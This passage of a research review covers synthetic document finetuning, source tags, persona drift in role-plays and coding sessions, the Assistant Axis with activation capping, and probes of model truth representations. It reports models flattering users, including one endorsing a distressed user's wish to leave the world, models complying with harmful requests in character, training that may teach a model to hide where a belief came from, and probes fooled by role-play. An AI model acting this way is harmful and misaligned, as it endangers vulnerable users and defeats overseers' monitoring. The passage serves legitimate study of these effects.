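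A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, behaved differently. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it went along with the tagged claim about 90 per cent of the time, but at most 20 per cent of its answers did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the tag. This result is disappointing for their purposes but successful as quarantine. The larger model also belongs to a later generation of Qwen, so its size may not explain the difference.

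Tagged models were also less likely than models given ordinary SDF to adopt claims about events after the training data ended. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that a model with no knowledge of an event attributes the claim to the prompt, the only place the claim has appeared.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards chosen behaviour, to stop the smaller model from mentioning the tag. They rewarded it only when it acted on the claim and never named the tag or prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. This raised the measured rate of belief, but they acknowledge that the model may only have learned not to mention the tag.

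### Signs of falsity inside the model

Because a model can learn to hide its source, they also examined its internal activity with the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words the model is closest to producing. At each layer, they took the ten strongest words and counted how many were on a list of about 50 English and Chinese terms for error and deception, such as "false", "mistaken" and "fake".

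Just after reading a false claim in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words among the ten, compared with 0.007 after a true claim. The tagged model averaged 0.013 after false claims and 0.010 after true ones, so by this measure it no longer distinguished them. An ordinary SDF model averaged 0.006 for its own implanted claim and 0.324 for claims implanted in other models, well below the original model's 0.534. This suggests that learning one falsehood makes a model respond less strongly to others, which fits the fall in reality separation.

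The low count for tagged claims is partly a general effect of training. When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements in the prompt without a tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the models they trained to use tags. They thought training might have made the lens less accurate, so they fitted a new one to each trained model, but the results hardly changed.

The falsity count also does not predict how firmly the tagged model holds particular claims. Sutradhar and Roger challenged the model twice on each of 80 facts, and it kept to the false version in 47 per cent of conversations. The correlation between a fact's falsity count and how often the model kept to the false version was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. After reinforcement learning the correlation was −0.37, so the count then had some predictive value.

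The word list has another weakness for studying fiction, because it covers error and deception but not pretence. A model that treated the tag as the premise of a story might produce no words like "false", just as someone watching *Hamlet* doesn't keep thinking that Hamlet's statements are mistaken. Adding words such as "fictional", "imaginary" and "hypothetical" would improve the test, especially since Slocum and colleagues used a probe and found some resemblance between implanted claims and hypothetical ones.

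### Whether a model learns more from a reliable source

People usually trust an encyclopedia more than an anonymous post. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can learn a similar habit from training alone.

In the experiment, meaningless aliases replaced the names of famous people. A training text might state that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and a separate text might ask what xyz did and answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for its source. Definitions with one string always matched the questions and answers, while definitions with the other never did. Neither string had a prior meaning, so the model could learn which was reliable only by comparing the definitions with the answers.

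In a second round of training, the model received definitions of new aliases but no questions about them. Later questions showed that it had learned more from the definitions marked with the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It became noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights, and it disappeared when the strings gave no information about reliability. When the strings were right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied on them too heavily, learning more from wrong definitions with the reliable string than from correct ones with the unreliable string.

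Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe to detect which string had accompanied an alias, using the model's activity while it answered a question. The probe failed with their standard word order. The string apparently affects how much the model learns from a definition during training, but the model doesn't seem to use it later. Human source memory seems to work differently, since a reader can consult it when asked about a claim.

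Calling this trust may also go too far. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions marked by a new string than with those marked by the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, and they note that they used only toy datasets.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether source credibility affects belief by making several versions of their realistic SDF documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody in particular. Models trained on the three versions believed the claims equally. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear.

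These results are compatible. In the experiment with aliases, the strings always indicated whether a definition would help the model predict other text, and the model had thousands of examples to learn this from. In ordinary writing, a famous university's name is a much less reliable indicator. The effect was also small, and Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents per claim, which may be enough to produce belief whatever the source. A test with a few thousand documents, around the point where belief first appears, would be more likely to detect a difference.

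Slocum and colleagues had a language model revise a set of poor documents in different ways. The originals contradicted each other, stated the claim vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with each other and clear about the claim increased belief in it substantially, and much more than making them look realistic did.

### Training on documents labelled as false

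Models often learn a false claim despite an explicit warning. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false account and identified which parts were untrue. Both warnings weakened belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. In another test, attributing the document to "Makebelievistan" worked no better.

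The models could understand the warnings. When Slocum and colleagues asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models recognized the notice and said the documents were false. General warnings to human readers were similarly ineffective in Marsh and Fazio's experiments, but those readers had to find the errors themselves, whereas the longer notice identified them for the models.

An instruction to pretend worked much better. Slocum and colleagues trained models on invented conversations in which the assistant stated a false claim. Each conversation began with instructions that called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. When the researchers removed the instructions and asked ordinary questions, the models didn't believe the claim, however plausible it was. The same approach only partly worked with documents instead of conversations.

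Slocum and colleagues speculate that an instruction to pretend makes training affect a role-playing part of the model rather than its usual truthful character. A simpler explanation is that the instructions already contain the claim, so the model can predict the assistant's answers without storing it, as it can with a fact tag. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarized the claim, and models trained with that warning still came to believe the plausible claims.

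### What a document tag keeps in

The short tag that Slocum and colleagues put on their SDF documents is meant to do less than Sutradhar and Roger's. It contains no claim, so it curbs only a model's tendency to bring up the subject. When training included both the tag and the ordinary web pages, models could almost never name the topic of their recent training when asked, but they believed the claim about as strongly as they did without them.

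Sometimes researchers want a model to act on an implanted fact. Some who use SDF to test how models behave found that their models could state the fact when asked but ignored it in tasks designed to depend on it, so they now leave out the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too. They also tried putting the prompts from those tasks before the training documents. This was their most effective way of getting models to use the fact, but it made some models write like web pages when they should have been answering as assistants.

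### Whether models might recognise stories written for them

AI developers have begun adding invented stories and articles about well-behaved AI to training text, in the hope that models will resemble the characters. An online essay, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that this might have the opposite effect on more capable models. The stories are machine-written, and nothing else in the training text refers to them, so a model might recognise them as fabricated. It might then adopt the character of a child who stops trusting its parents after discovering that they have hidden the real world from it. The writer calls the argument speculative and supports it with the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

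Models can already often tell when a document is synthetic. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how machine-generated their SDF documents looked. It rated those on most topics as highly synthetic, often almost as synthetic as documents carrying an explicit warning, but it still came to believe the claims after training on them. After training, models rated the documents on their own topic as more realistic than the original model had. For some plausible claims, they rated the documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

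No experiment has shown that a model goes from recognising the stories to distrusting the people who made them. One reply to the essay points out that, to make that step, a model would have to understand its own situation while it was still being trained, or later recall the stories in detail and reason about them. Developers also use synthetic text for many other purposes, so it isn't clear why a model would object to these stories in particular.

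The writer answers that the existing experiments are too small to settle the question. By the writer's figures, developers have used about 11 billion tokens of synthetic stories, 550 times the 20 million that Slocum and colleagues used per claim. More capable models might also represent such stories differently from ordinary text, as Llama already does with claims that contradict basic knowledge.

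Both sides support telling models openly that the stories are synthetic. The results with labelled documents suggest that a label would do little to stop a model from absorbing plausible content, and here the developers want the model to absorb it. But those experiments measured only belief in the claims, not whether a label changes a model's attitude to its developers.

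## How a model's character changes in long role-plays and conversations

The phrase "persona drift" covers two opposite changes. Suppose a user asks a model to play a vampire, and fifty exchanges later it is answering in the polite, orderly manner of the Assistant. The model has failed to sustain the pretence, but nothing has leaked out of the fiction. Now suppose the user ends the game, asks for help with a tax form, and gets an answer that still sounds like the vampire. This is a possible leak, because the character has displaced the Assistant outside the game.

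Most research on long role-plays measures the loss of an assigned character. Researchers have also studied how models lose the Assistant's character, but mainly in conversations without fiction. Unlike the effects of training, these changes last only as long as the conversation.

### Assigned characters fade

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in others the user asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as planning four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions at each, to compare early and late answers.

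As the conversations went on, the models showed less of the character's knowledge and style and stepped out of character more often. The decline was steeper when the user gave them tasks. Their answers on a personality questionnaire also shifted from the character's traits toward those of the same model with no character assigned. All the conversations were short enough for the models to process in full, so the instructions to play the character were still in the context.

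As the role-play continued, the models became less willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what we would expect if villainous characters had been taking over. At the start, models playing a character complied with such requests more often than the same models without one, but this difference shrank over time. After long interviews, the models playing characters also refused harmless requests more often.

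Newer models lose assigned characters too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Four model judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 after 28 messages, only 14 of them from the student.

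The Assistant may return so easily partly because it stays somewhat active during role-play. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared a small Gemma model answering as the Assistant, playing a character such as a janitor or a dog, and writing a story. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. At the middle layer they examined, the Assistant's answers shared 44 prominent components with the role-play but only 7 with the stories. Strengthening a few components made the model behave like the Assistant. In the later layers, the remaining components of this kind were partly active during role-play but inactive in stories. The evidence for this last finding is thin, because there were only five such components at the middle layer and two at the last layer studied.

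### A persona in the conversation that isn't speaking

A model can also lose a character abruptly. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an incident with Paul, an AI agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on Discord. After a series of automated "heartbeat" messages, which prompt an agent to check whether anything needs doing, the agent answered a greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also denied that it could reach the user on Discord, where they were already talking.

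A software fault caused the failure. The program sent Paul's description when a session began but left it out of every later request. Those requests still included the conversation history, in which the model had been speaking as Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive messages had gradually displaced the persona. But when he kept the description in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request to the model, none of 46 tests reproduced the failure.

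This fault made an experiment possible. Without the description, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in at least one of three ways: the agent repeated the automated acknowledgement, failed to recognise the channel, or treated Paul as a third party. With the description in every request, none of 20 sessions went wrong in these ways. One heartbeat message was enough to cause the failure, and sending 15 did not make it more likely. Restoring the description brought Paul back every time Fraile Navarro tried it, including in five conversations where the agent had already begun to treat Paul as somebody else.

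Fraile Navarro concludes that a persona can be *represented* in a conversation without being *enacted*. The model has information about Paul but doesn't speak as Paul. Ordinary conversation can conceal the difference, because the confused agent sometimes resumed a normal conversation when the user contradicted it ("I'm reading you on Discord, mate"). Fraile Navarro then asked such agents who was speaking. By his final coding, only 1 of 18 answered primarily as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the description.

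He developed that coding after the judges disagreed about the original categories, although the original coding gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17). Even the agents that had kept the description mentioned the underlying model, in answers such as "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood". The measure therefore depends on which name the agent treats as itself and which it treats as a label or a piece of machinery. The study covers only one model and one software system. Like the example of the vampire fading into the Assistant, it concerns the loss of an assigned character.

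The agent sometimes continued as Paul after his description was removed. It did so in all 20 sessions where the preceding exchange was a conversation with a person that included many details about him. This resembles a leak, since the character outlasted the instruction to play it, but nobody had told the model to stop, and the conversation gave it good reason to continue.

### The Assistant Axis

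A researcher can compare a model's portrayal of HAL 9000 with the film, but it is harder to tell when a model has stopped being the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of this in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For each role, they combined five sets of instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers, then discarded those that another model judged to be out of character. Averaging the activations over the remaining answers gave a list of numbers, or vector, for each role. They made another vector from answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

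*Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations across the roles*

Projecting a later answer's activations onto this axis measures how far they point toward the Assistant. Lu and colleagues also found the direction along which the role vectors varied most, which was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models. Characters like ghosts and bards were at one end, and consultants and reviewers were at the other, with the default Assistant almost at the extreme of that end.

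Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it replied that it had been born in São Paulo. When they pushed Llama and Gemma even further, both models wrote mystical, poetic prose.

To see whether models move along the axis by themselves, Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Each conversation ran for up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user, and the model being tested received no system prompt. It stayed within the Assistant's usual range when the user wanted help with code or writing. It moved far toward the other end when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed it on philosophical questions about its own awareness.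 All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user.

The measurements only partly support the idea that a model's character drifts gradually, with each shift building on the last. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next answer, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Lu and colleagues infer that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. These two influences are hard to separate, because someone who has confided in a model for ten turns will write a different eleventh message from someone who has been debugging code.

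If the latest message matters most, an ordinary request should return the model to its Assistant character, and in one role-play it did. When the user told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, Qwen's position dropped immediately. Questions about the broker's background lowered it, while requests for practical explanations raised it until it was back in the normal range. Qwen had consistently supplied unethical information until then, but it now refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns.

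A role's distance from the Assistant only roughly predicts whether a model will comply with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer one question in a role and then gave it a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the Assistant, the more often it complied, with a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52). But the demon role complied more than the angel role, though the two are about equally far from the Assistant. The role's instructions also still applied when the harmful request came, so the results show how Qwen behaves in character, not whether the role leaked into its behavior outside the fiction.

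### Limiting how far a model can move

Lu and colleagues propose "activation capping", which prevents a model's position from falling below a minimum. At each chosen layer, the program changes the activations as follows:

*h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)*

Here *h* stands for the activations, *v* for the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of one, *⟨h, v⟩* for the current position and *τ* for the minimum. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the *min* term is −3, so the formula adds three units of the axis and moves the position to 5. If the position is already 5 or higher, the formula leaves the activations unchanged.

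Capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the harmful replies came from prompts that deliberately assign a harmful persona. The researchers also chose the cap by its results on these tests, so the figures probably overstate its benefits slightly.

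Lu and colleagues also replayed a few conversations in which drift arises without such a prompt. In one, a simulated user in growing distress tells Llama that they want to leave the world behind, and Llama endorses the idea. With capping, Llama recognises the distress and suggests talking to other people. In another, Qwen encourages a user's belief that they have awakened a new kind of mind, and the capped version responds more cautiously. These replays are encouraging, but they are too few to show how often capping would help real users. None of the three models tested was at the frontier, and none reasons at length before answering.

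### Drift in coding sessions

The therapy and philosophy conversations contain strong emotion or talk about the model's inner life, which could cause its character to change. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the less dramatic setting of people using a model for hours to write software. They collected 57 real working sessions, 48 of them on software and most of the others on research or writing. The main session has 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, which are single actions such as editing a file or running a test.

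At various points, Ding and colleagues copied the conversation so far and questioned the model in the copy, so the original was undisturbed. They told the model to set the coding task aside and asked something unrelated, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python and praise it after a coding session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual Assistant. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure.

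The test covered 23 models from 10 organisations. For 17 of them, answers scored at least 0.3 points lower after the main session than after the filler. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session, the gap ranged from −0.15 (answers slightly more like the Assistant after the main session) to 0.83. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 was close to zero, so newer models also differ widely.

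The change usually appeared early and did not keep growing. It also remained after compaction, when a coding agent summarises a conversation that has become too long. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by only −0.03 points.

The measured size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5. When five judges from different model families scored the answers, some found a gap in the opposite direction, and their combined estimate was about 1 per cent of the scale. The ranking of models was more stable. Counts of hedging and expressive phrases, which don't require a judge, also showed a change.

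It's also debatable whether a model that recommends Python has lost the Assistant's character. When asked directly what they were, the models still mostly answered as the Assistant would, but their willingness to express preferences changed. In the comparison of 23 models, every model continued a session that Claude had written, so the other models may have been picking up Claude's manner.

Nobody in these sessions asked for a story or a character, so a model's manner can change without any fiction. Danilov and colleagues found something similar inside Gemma and Llama. Some of the components they studied distinguish the detached Assistant from a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which a model plays a character or writes a story. When a user expressed strong emotion to the ordinary Assistant, the model sometimes entered this state and became theatrical. Gemma did so at once, and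 Llama over several turns. A theatrical answer after a long role-play is therefore weak evidence of a leak, because an emotional conversation without role-play might also have produced it.

### Why characters change

One proposed cause is fading attention. A language model chooses each word by giving different weights to different parts of the text it has read. As a conversation grows, that weight is spread over more text, which can leave less for the opening instructions. Li and co-workers (2024), whose study Leins and colleagues review, found significant drift within eight rounds and suggested this mechanism. It would explain why HAL 9000 fades although his description is still in the context. It cannot explain the loss of the Assistant in the conversations of Lu and colleagues, because those had no system prompt. Length alone doesn't explain the coding results either, since the filler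 was just as long.

Another possibility is that the model treats the accumulated text as evidence about who is speaking. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B answered a question about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The same model, without the role instructions, then read these answers. It gave their opening words a low probability, but over the next several dozen tokens it came to predict the text almost as well as a model that had the instructions. The paper tentatively compares this to Bayesian updating, in which a reader starts with an expectation and revises it as evidence arrives:

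*odds after reading = odds before × (probability of the text from a pirate ÷ probability of the text from the Assistant)*

Suppose the odds are initially 99 to 1 in favour of the Assistant, and a pirate is three times as likely as the Assistant to produce each nautical phrase. Five independent phrases shift the odds by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. The odds are then 243 to 99 in favour of the pirate, a probability of about 71 per cent.

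This account can explain both kinds of drift. When a model playing a vampire keeps supplying recipes and itineraries, its text looks more and more like the Assistant's, which would explain why assigned characters fade faster when the user brings tasks. The experiment is only weak support, however, because any good text predictor adapts to a style it has just read, whether or not it represents a speaker. Paul's case is also hard to explain this way, because a long history of speaking as Paul should have been strong evidence, but one heartbeat message usually outweighed it. For the account to fit, recent text would have to count for much more than older text.

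The evidence can also come from the other participant. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Two copies of the same model settled into a style characteristic of that model, even when neither had a side to argue. When different models debated, each moved toward the other's style, but some moved more than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which adopted its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The conversation so far therefore can't fully explain a model's behavior, because each model also has a style it tends to return to.

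Trained agreeableness is a third possible explanation. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This would naturally explain why Qwen encouraged the user who thought they had awakened it. Leins and colleagues suggest that it could also draw models away from characters who behave in socially undesirable ways, such as an inattentive student. But a user who asks a model to play a vampire presumably wants it to stay in character, so an agreeable model should do so. Agreeableness also doesn't explain why the models tested by Luz de Araujo and colleagues refused more requests as the role-play went on.

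Fading attention may therefore explain part of the loss of an assigned character, and agreeableness may explain part of the behaviour with vulnerable users. The accumulated-evidence explanation covers the most cases, but nobody has tested it directly against the other two.

### Reminding a model of its character

If the instructions fade, repeating them should help. Leins and colleagues compared five kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. Some repeated the student's full description, and others told the model in two sentences to remember it. Reminders came either on a fixed schedule or whenever the symptom score had moved too far from its starting value. For the fifth kind, another model checked which symptoms had changed and wrote a specific instruction. The percentages below compare how fast the score fell once reminders could take effect.

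| Reminder | Score near the start | Score at the end | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | n/a |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

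All the reminders slowed the loss of the character, but none stopped it. Giving a reminder only after the model drifted had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule. The specific instructions worked far better, but the model that wrote them had access to the ratings the researchers later used to measure success, so it could correct exactly the behaviours those ratings covered. The student might not have seemed so much more convincing on a different measure.

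Ding and colleagues tried the reverse by reminding models, in a short exchange, that they are AI assistants without preferences. Nearly all the models then scored close to the maximum, which is hardly surprising because the reminder contains the answer that the scoring rewards. The exchange also includes a request for a strictly formatted reply, and on other formatting tasks it did no better than a similar exchange that didn't mention the Assistant. Ding and colleagues conclude that the exchange works as a general reset.

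A developer who wants a model to play a convincing vampire needs the opposite remedy from one who wants a dependable Assistant. Limiting how far the model can move from the Assistant persona, for example, would probably make it a worse vampire.

### What a test for leaks would need

To find out whether a character leaks, an experimenter needs to end the role-play explicitly, for example by saying that the game is over and the next questions are for the Assistant. The experimenter must also remove any standing instruction to play the character. Otherwise, a model that continues as the vampire is only following its instructions. The experimenter should then ask questions that the vampire and the Assistant would answer differently, such as how to treat a rude neighbour.

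The control should be an equally long conversation on similar subjects without a character. The leak is the rate of vampire-like answers after the role-play minus the rate after the control. Meaningless filler would be a poor control, because ordinary conversation can also change a model's manner. A third group, with the same role-play but no announcement that the game is over, would show how much the announcement changes the answers.

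None of these studies meets all of the requirements. Ding and colleagues come closest, since they tell the model to set its task aside and use a control of the same length, but their sessions involve no role-play. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compare long role-plays with equally long conversations without a character, but they never end the role-play. Their experiment could test for leaks if they removed the character's description and announced the end of the role-play before the final questions.

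The closest evidence of carry-over comes from models that process images as well as text. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) reports an experiment that gave these models one personality and then switched them to the opposite one in the same conversation. The models largely followed the new instruction. On a scale with a maximum of 5, their neuroticism averaged 4.375 when the new personality was neurotic and 1.000 when it was calm. But the new personality was generally weaker than when the models received it at the start of a conversation, which the paper attributes to traces of the old one.

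Such traces would be a leak from one character to another. However, the comparison conversations were shorter, and a personality assigned late in a conversation might be weaker whatever came before it. A group that had an equally long neutral conversation before receiving its personality would separate the effect of the earlier character from the effect of length. The experiment also never returned the models to the Assistant.

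## What a model treats as true during and after a fictional conversation

A model can sound like its character without treating the character's claims as true. A model playing a medieval physician may recommend bleeding a patient while its activations still represent bleeding as useless. Researchers examine the activations as well as the answers because the answers alone can't show this difference.

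### How a probe reads truth

To build a linear probe, researchers collect a model's activations for many answers that they know to be true or false. A statistical method called logistic regression then gives each number in the activations a weight, so that the weighted sum is high for true answers and low for false ones:

*score = w · h + b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far a new answer's activations lie along it. A positive score means the probe classifies the answer as factual.

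Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe of this kind on Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations at the answer itself, so they could score answers that the model would never have chosen. They summarised the scores as a margin:

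*margin = sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)*

Suppose that "no" scores 3 on the question about sound and "yes" scores −2. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If "no" scores −1 and "yes" scores 2 after a conversation, the question adds −3, and the probe now classifies the false answer, "yes", as factual.

A probe may detect something that only correlates with truth. Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated this by telling Gemma that it was "opposite day" and showing it two examples of reversed answers. Gemma followed the instruction, and its accuracy on general science questions fell from 99 to 12 per cent, but the probe's scores for true and false answers also swapped. Gemma presumably still knew the science, so the probe must partly have learned to detect which answer the situation called for. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples,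 with the correct labels, to the probe's training data and used this more robust probe for their main experiments.

### Claims that change sides

They then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, which Shanahan and Singler had published earlier, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a role-play, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. As each conversation progressed, Lampinen and colleagues tested general science questions and questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are conscious experiences, such as what it is like to see red.)

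The margin stayed about the same for general science, but in both conversations it fell below zero for questions about the topic, so the probe rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Gemma's own answers also became less accurate. Its accuracy fell from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras and from 86 to 36 per cent on questions about consciousness, but it only fell to 95 per cent on general science. The effect spread a little beyond the topic. After the conversation in which the model calls itself a god, accuracy on questions such as "Are you a large language model?" fell from 90 to 63 per cent.

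The consciousness results depend on counting "no" as the true answer to the question about qualia, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras conversation mostly avoids this problem. Gemma changed in much the same way when it wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so the effect doesn't require another model's words. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed less, and a 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed, perhaps because it followed the conversation less well.

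Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations before it answers. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to say "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. Adding it after the chakras conversation made Gemma more likely to say "no", though after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely. A developer who has tested steering only on short prompts therefore can't assume that it will work in a long role-play. The reversal doesn't show that the representations the probe reads cause Gemma's answers, because the steering direction came from a different point in the text, just before the answer.

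### When the text is clearly a story

Neither conversation was labelled as fiction. For comparison, Lampinen and colleagues used two exchanges in which the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one. The margin hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed more after a story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious, but still much less than after the first two conversations.

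This looks like successful quarantine, perhaps because of the explicit frame. But the stories also differ from the conversations in who makes the claims. In the chakras conversation, the model writes that it is a god, while in the stories it narrates what happens to somebody else. A model's own earlier statements can have a special influence. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how a model's answers steer its later ones, and reports that removing a single direction from the activations stopped this in all 22 models tested. So Gemma may have changed less after the stories because it had made no claims of its own.

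An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by replaying the chakras conversation with one extra line at the start, in which the user says they are improvising a scene together. If the frame protects the model, the margin should stay positive even though the model still speaks in the first person.

### A role or a changed belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the representation follows the role the model is playing, while the model's underlying knowledge stays the same. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. As Gemma read the argument, the margin swung with the side it was playing. A change of role also partly undid the effect of the chakras conversation. When the researchers added an exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies, the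 margin moved substantially back toward the truth but did not become positive.

Speed alone doesn't rule out a change of belief, since a person can change her mind several times during a debate. In the chakras conversation, Gemma answered as if the false claims were true, and its internal states also represented them as true. These are two of the three signs of belief under a functional definition. The third is using the claim in inferences.

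The two readings make different predictions. If Gemma is only playing a role, its activations should still contain the information that chakras lack these powers. It should stop treating the claim that chakras have them as true when the role ends, and should not rely on that claim in unrelated tasks. If its belief has changed, Gemma should continue to treat the claim as true after the role ends, and the claim should affect its answers to questions the character would never discuss.

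In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a Harry Potter wizard and a medieval physician. They paired the same instruction to play the character with either the true answer or the character's false one, and tested whether probes could tell the two answers apart. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true answer above a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

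Several existing probes failed. One scored 0.90 on Llama 3.3 70B when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters. When both the true and false answers followed the instruction to play the character, it scored only 0.33, which means it tended to rank falsehoods above truths. Further tests suggested that many probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions. In one test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and most of the probes scored "[11]", which is wrong but correctly formatted, higher than "(13)".

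Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, and labelled each answer by whether it was actually true. This probe scored 0.98 when Llama was told to play a character. Llama's activations therefore still distinguished truth from falsehood when it was told to be a flat-earther, as the role-play reading predicts. The probe did worst on characters from fiction.

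This probe succeeded where that of Lampinen and colleagues failed, although both had been trained on deliberately reversed answers and both studies included Gemma 3 27B. The length of the exchanges may explain the difference, since von Klinski and colleagues used a short instruction and one question, whereas the chakras conversation ran for several turns. Running their probe on that conversation would be a good test. If it still separated true from false answers about chakras, the case for a changed belief would be much weaker. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even context with no bearing on a statement's truth had a sizeable effect on the statement's position along the directions such probes use.

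Behavioural evidence also favours the role-play reading, at least for shallow training. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure such as Darwin. They wrote a false claim from the figure's time as the model's own answer, for example that an invisible aether carries light, and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by these claims 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for true claims that the figure would also have accepted. It often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character. When asked related questions, it used the false claims in its answers about a third of the time.

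### Arguing and reading

Long contexts change a model's answers even when nobody has asked it to play a character. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's stated belief as its answer when asked for its position, and its behaviour as the action it chooses from several in a task, such as booking a vegan restaurant. A belief shift is a change in either after the model has taken in some context.

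They compared deliberate persuasion with ordinary reading. In the debates, two models took opposite sides for ten rounds. In the persuasion tests, one model tried to change the other's mind with a particular technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. For ordinary reading, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words or did their own web research. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, with stated belief first and behaviour second. The persuasion figures are for giving facts.

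| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
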